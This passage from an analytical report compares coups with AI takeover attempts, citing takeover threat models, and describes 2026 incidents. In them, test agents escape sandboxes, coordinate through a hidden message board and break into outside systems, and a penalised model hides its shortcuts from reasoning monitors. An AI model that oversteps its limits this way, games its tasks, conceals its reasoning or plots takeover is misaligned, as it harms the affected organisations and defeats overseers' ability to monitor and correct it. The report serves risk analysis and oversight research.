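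Some early attempts could be misjudgements. If many systems estimate their chances of seizing power and a few guess much too high, the overconfident ones will tend to act first and usually fail. More capable systems should make fewer such mistakes. Carlsmith therefore expects warning shots to become rarer as AI improves, even if nobody has made its goals safer, and thinks people may wrongly take the decline as a sign that they have solved the problem. The history of coups supports his caution, since attempts have become rarer without becoming much less likely to succeed.

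### Would it need accomplices?

Coup plotters need other officers to join them or stand aside, but a single AI system with a decisive strategic advantage would need no help from other AI systems. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any one system from gaining such an advantage, but probably only by using other powerful AI systems to keep it in check. Those systems might then be able to take over together.

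Copies of one model could make unusually good accomplices. Carlsmith suggests that they may share information and coordinate much better than groups of people. A human plotter has to approach officers without knowing whether they will report him. Copies might avoid this problem, because a system that knows its own goals has a good idea of its copies' goals. This last point is an inference. The similarity between copies could also work in people's favour, because if one copy is inclined to report a plot, the others probably are as well.

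Overseers could make such plots harder by limiting how AI systems communicate. Carlsmith considers this a neglected defence, at least against systems only somewhat more capable than people. An AI system might also need human helpers, whom it could pay, persuade or blackmail. It would then face some of the same risks as a colonel looking for allies.

AI systems could overwhelm people even without a joint plan. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith describes two systems that escape in different countries and have never been in contact. People may deal with the first escape before the second begins if the two are six months apart, but may lose control of both systems if the escapes are days apart. A war or natural disaster could prompt many systems to act at about the same time, because it would improve all their chances.

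If one AI system visibly tried to seize power, others might join because they expected it to win and wanted a share of the power. Singh found that officers in a coup also side with whoever they expect to win. His work suggests that if the first attempt failed quickly and publicly, the remaining systems might conclude that the next one would fail too. That belief would protect people only while those systems needed one another's support.

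### What a failure would reveal about other systems

A failed coup exposes disloyal officers because it forces many of them to take sides within hours. If developers catch a single AI system early, no other system has had to choose, so the developers may learn nothing about unrelated models. One colonel's disloyalty is weak evidence of another's, but copies of a model start from the same software, so if one tries to escape, its developers have good reason to distrust them all. This report infers both points from how coups and AI models work, and the writers on AI do not make them.

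Tests may not show which other systems are dangerous. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system would have reason to behave well both in a test and after its release, until it judged that seeking power was worth the risk. Rulers have the same problem with officers who waited to see how a coup would go. Developers have one advantage over rulers because they can put copies of a model through thousands of staged opportunities to rebel, though this helps less if the model can tell that they are staged.

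The threat of exposure could lead to another attempt. Carlsmith notes that catching one system could worsen the position of others, which may give them a reason to act. After failed coups in Haiti and Ghana, the plotters' allies acted within days or weeks. AI systems can act much faster than army units, so the dangerous period after a failed attempt might be shorter and more intense.

### Purging a technology people depend on

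Dictators are often reluctant to purge soldiers they need, such as those who fight jihadists in Niger. People who relied on AI for their work, medicine and defence would have a similar problem on a much larger scale.

Carlsmith illustrates the pressure to use dangerous AI by imagining chimpanzees that scientists have made cleverer than people. The chimps will design vaccines, business plans and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would take power if they got a good opportunity. During a pandemic or a close election, somebody will use them anyway, and those who refuse will fall behind. Carlsmith thinks the same could happen with AI, and that careful developers could fully understand the danger but be unable to stop others from taking the risk.

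A failed attempt could make people more dependent on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that after a disaster, companies might argue that the world needs better AI to protect it. People may also use some AI systems to guard against others, much as some rulers create a loyal guard to balance the army. In 2023, the commander of such a guard overthrew Niger's president. Such a guard adds protection only while its interests differ from those of the forces it is watching.

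In other ways AI would be easier to purge than an army. A company can withdraw a model quickly, and the model has no relatives or regiment to retaliate. The difficulty of building advanced AI also matters. One person in the discussion of *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that regulation would work surprisingly well if advanced AI requires specialised hardware that only very large companies can afford, but poorly if anyone could build it on an old laptop.

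If a model was misaligned because of how its developers trained it, removing it would not be enough, since they might get the same result the next time. Similarly, a ruler who replaces his generals leaves the soldiers' grievances in place. Repeated purges could also make the problem harder to see, because developers who discard every model they catch and keep the rest may end up with models that are better at hiding. That is less likely if they also find out why the models they caught were misaligned.

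### A takeover could end the sequence

Coups and AI takeovers differ most in what would follow a success. A successful coup changes who controls a state, but others can still seize that state. Much of the coup trap comes from this, and most of the evidence for the trap comes from successful coups. A decisive AI takeover might leave people with no means of taking power back, in which case the attempts would end with the first success. The coup trap is therefore poor evidence that AI takeover attempts would keep recurring. The relevant evidence concerns what happens after failed coups, and there is much less of it. This conclusion is an inference from the coup studies and from Carlsmith's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

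Researchers can compare successful coups with failed ones because about half of the recorded attempts succeeded. They could not do the same for AI takeovers if a decisive takeover ended human control. Any record that people were still free to study would contain only failures, whatever the true odds had been, so a success rate of zero would not by itself show that the risk was low.

Ten failed attempts by AI systems to seize power would be strong evidence that those attempts had poor odds. If each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, all ten would fail only about once in a thousand times. If each had a 5 percent chance, all ten would fail about 60 percent of the time. The failures would be much weaker evidence about an eleventh attempt by a more capable system.

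A takeover might also be less final than this. Carlsmith considers cases in which people can't remove a system, perhaps because it has made too many copies of itself, and settle for sharing power with it. He calls such a situation dire and doubts it would be stable, since the system would have the motive and the opportunity to keep gaining power. These cases are closer to the aftermath of a coup, because further attempts are likely and the outcome is still open.

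Several AI systems could also go on fighting one another after people had lost control. The result might look like a coup trap, with one system after another seizing power, but that would not necessarily help people. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have no say in how humans run the world, even though no single human rules it.

### Coups by people using AI

AI could also help people stage coups. Plotters have always needed many others to cooperate, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) interviews Davidson about the argument, starting with how people stage coups without AI.

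The three researchers describe several ways AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leader of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him. These would pass security checks and act on his orders once the army had adopted them. A few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and develop weapons.

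Using military robots that follow orders in place of soldiers would weaken the main obstacle to a coup, which is that people can refuse to take part. Plotters have to convince many officers within hours that the coup will succeed, but they would not need to convince robots. They would also run less risk of betrayal because they would need fewer accomplices. If each accomplice has an independent 5 percent chance of informing on the plot, the chance that at least one will do so is 64 percent with 20 accomplices and about 10 percent with two. These effects on deterrence are inferred from coup research, and the percentages are only an illustration.

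Punishment would still deter human plotters who used AI, since they could still go to prison. But a plotter who avoided prison might only need another copy of the software to try again, whereas a colonel who fails loses allies he may have spent years winning over. Investigators would have to search AI systems for hidden loyalties as well as question suspects. A loyalty they missed could be more dangerous than the sympathisers who survive an ordinary purge, because every copy of the system might share it.

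Electoral bargains could also become somewhat less effective at preventing coups. They give politicians whose support plotters need a reason to refuse it, but refusal would matter less to a plotter who needs neither soldiers nor politicians. Rulers already in office may benefit most, because they could order the army to adopt AI systems loyal to them and then carry out a self-coup.

An AI-enabled coup might also be harder to reverse. A ruler whose forces were all loyal machines would have little to fear from the rival military units that threaten the winners of an ordinary coup. The first successful coup could then prevent later ones, as a takeover by AI itself might, though a person would be in charge.

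A person who attempted a coup using AI might not stay in charge. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves, since the plotter would have to trust them and could not easily use people to control them. The commenter adds that if the systems did hand power back, that would be a sign that developers had succeeded in making them obedient.

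Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups. In an army, thousands of soldiers each decide whether to obey, so some may refuse even if most don't. Copies of one AI model would probably all make the same decision. A rule against helping with coups could therefore stop a plot completely if it held, but if a plotter found a way to remove it, all the copies might help.

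## How have developers and governments reacted when AI systems exceeded their limits?

In 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The systems were trying to solve exercises their developers had set, not to take power, so the incidents are relevant here only to whether overseers grow stronger after a visible failure. Both companies tightened their controls, but they had missed or misjudged earlier signs. European regulators questioned the companies and were still assessing their answers in early December.

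### Two escapes at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which can take actions on a computer, inside sealed-off environments without direct internet access. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped these environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

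OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they left one another messages in a shared software service and divided up the work. Some refused to take part because they judged the break-in unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This is some evidence that copies of a model can make different choices, although two different models were involved.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. The security team took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the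 next day, agents had found a new way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board.

The second escape was close to a retry, since both involved copies of the same research model. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it found, but the agents still had the same reason to look for others. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution.

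On 19 July a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the shared service. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this. The activity set off an alert, and the next day investigators linked it to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main research model. It moved the model's files to restricted storage. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part, stayed on sale with the safeguards that the test versions had lacked. OpenAI later found that its standard customer set-up could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in a similar test.

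The company also slowed its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company also expanded its automated monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models being watched. If staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. Such a rule might have stopped the agents in June. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

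It is unclear how much of this was a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the break-in, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and its policy called for a pause in that case. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), though it said the incident had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety.

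### How one company's failure exposed another's

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did not have to break out because a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

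In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained that the earliest of these incidents had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

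Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. It had first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with its models. If it had stopped there, it would have fixed the internet connection and learned much less about its models. In a later assessment, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to escape oversight.

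#### Repairs and unknown causes

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it began the review. Before restarting them, it added a system that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and it asked outside testers to check that their environments were sealed. It also paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mythos 5 remained available to selected partners without its cybersecurity safeguards.

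When Anthropic simulated the kind of situation Mythos 5 had faced, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers learn little from such failures because they can't trace the cause. Anthropic's experience partly supports them, because the company found no single cause for the biased reasoning. But when it trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating was possible, then placed it in simulations based partly on the 2026 incidents, the model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked other simulated systems. The original version and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Flawed exercises can produce this kind of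 behaviour, and developers can look for them. Anthropic had already flagged more than a tenth of its training exercises for various faults that spring, and it admits that some flawed ones still got through.

The two companies' reactions are evidence that developers would not simply ignore a warning. Both published embarrassing details and agreed to outside investigations, and Anthropic treated a competitor's failure as a reason to check itself. Senior figures at both companies also signed a public letter asking for government help to build a way to slow the most advanced AI if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the letter had led to the pauses.

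The pauses were partial, though. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that people would need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge.

### Europe's questions

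The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, reacted more slowly. In October it sent both companies requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

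The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

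The AI Act may not cover these incidents because it exempts research, and both companies' models were being tested when they broke into other systems. The Commission might still argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, regulators may have little power over a model until its developer releases it, even though all the damage in the 2026 incidents happened during testing.

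One reason for the delay is that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after both companies had disclosed the break-ins. An investigation also has to establish facts and let companies respond. A dictator who has just survived a coup skips both steps, which is one reason he can act so fast and also why he punishes so many innocent people.

### The American withdrawal order

The United States had shown in June how quickly a government can remove a model. On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. To ensure it complied, the company disabled both models for everyone by the end of the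 evening.

The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way for users to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could find too. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the White House called the order "a last resort" after a warning from a trusted partner, later identified as Amazon, while Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum. The Council on Foreign Relations reports other explanations, including a wider quarrel between the company and the administration. In all of these accounts, the government was responding to what people might do with the models or to how the company had behaved, not to an AI takeover attempt.

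The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Willison, 2026). By then Anthropic had added a stronger safeguard, which government researchers tested. Some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Officials thus made an exception for users who needed the model for defence, much as dictators hesitate to purge soldiers who are fighting the regime's enemies.

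The order worked within hours because Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed. It could not have recalled a copy running on someone else's computers. The table shows that the order's speed did not reflect how much harm the models had done.

| Event | Reaction | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see agents reach the internet, late May | OpenAI blocks the test, 20 July | About 8 weeks |
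| A Claude model breaks into real systems, January | Anthropic discovers it, August | About 7 months |
| OpenAI discloses its role in a break-in, 21 July | Anthropic begins its own search, 23 July | 2 days |
| OpenAI discloses its role in a break-in, 21 July | The European Commission sends questions, October | 10 to 12 weeks |
| The US government orders a withdrawal, 12 June | Anthropic disables both models, 12 June | Hours |

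The fastest government action followed a suspected weakness that, according to Anthropic, had led to no known harm. A different government, with different legal powers, responded more slowly to the actual break-ins. Switching off a model was easy once somebody with authority decided to act, but noticing the problem and agreeing on what it meant took far longer.

### When a penalty hides the problem

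Even a quick response can make a problem harder to see. Google described such a case in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces as it works through a task. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The fall in open discussion therefore did not mean the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

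A purge can fail in a similar way if an officer who used to complain openly learns from it to keep his complaints to himself. Google's penalty apparently made the same model less likely to mention what it was doing. A purge can also remove a ruler's open critics and miss his quiet enemies, but that parallel is less close because those enemies existed before the purge. Both comparisons are loose, because taking a shortcut is not plotting a rebellion, and the model may not have intended to conceal anything.

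Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic also tries to avoid such penalties, but found in spring 2026 that some of its training runs had applied them by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic use written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, so a model that stopped mentioning its misconduct would weaken one of their main defences.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor even without such a penalty. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, those that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated as true the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

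### If the system were trying to win

An AI system that wanted power would have reasons to hide its actions, and these agents mostly had no such reasons. Anthropic's models did not try to conceal what they were doing, yet one incident went unnoticed for seven months. OpenAI's agents left messages in a service the company ran, and staff who saw some of the messages did not realize they were important. A system trying to avoid notice could presumably have gone undetected for longer.

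The developers could also shut down the models easily once they understood the problem, because the models ran on the developers' own computers. The incidents therefore can't show whether developers could contain a system that had copied itself elsewhere or was working to stop them. The incidents can't show how the public would react to a deliberate attempt to seize power, either. People might demand far more than a two-week pause, particularly if the attempt caused deaths.

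It is also too early to know whether the new controls will last. In early December 2026 the companies' changes were less than five months old, whereas researchers found that dictators gained power for about two years after a failed coup. Monitoring is expensive, and competition gives each company a reason to cut back on it once concern fades. The incidents so far are better evidence that overseers can be slow to recognise a failure than that they would respond strongly to a serious attempt.
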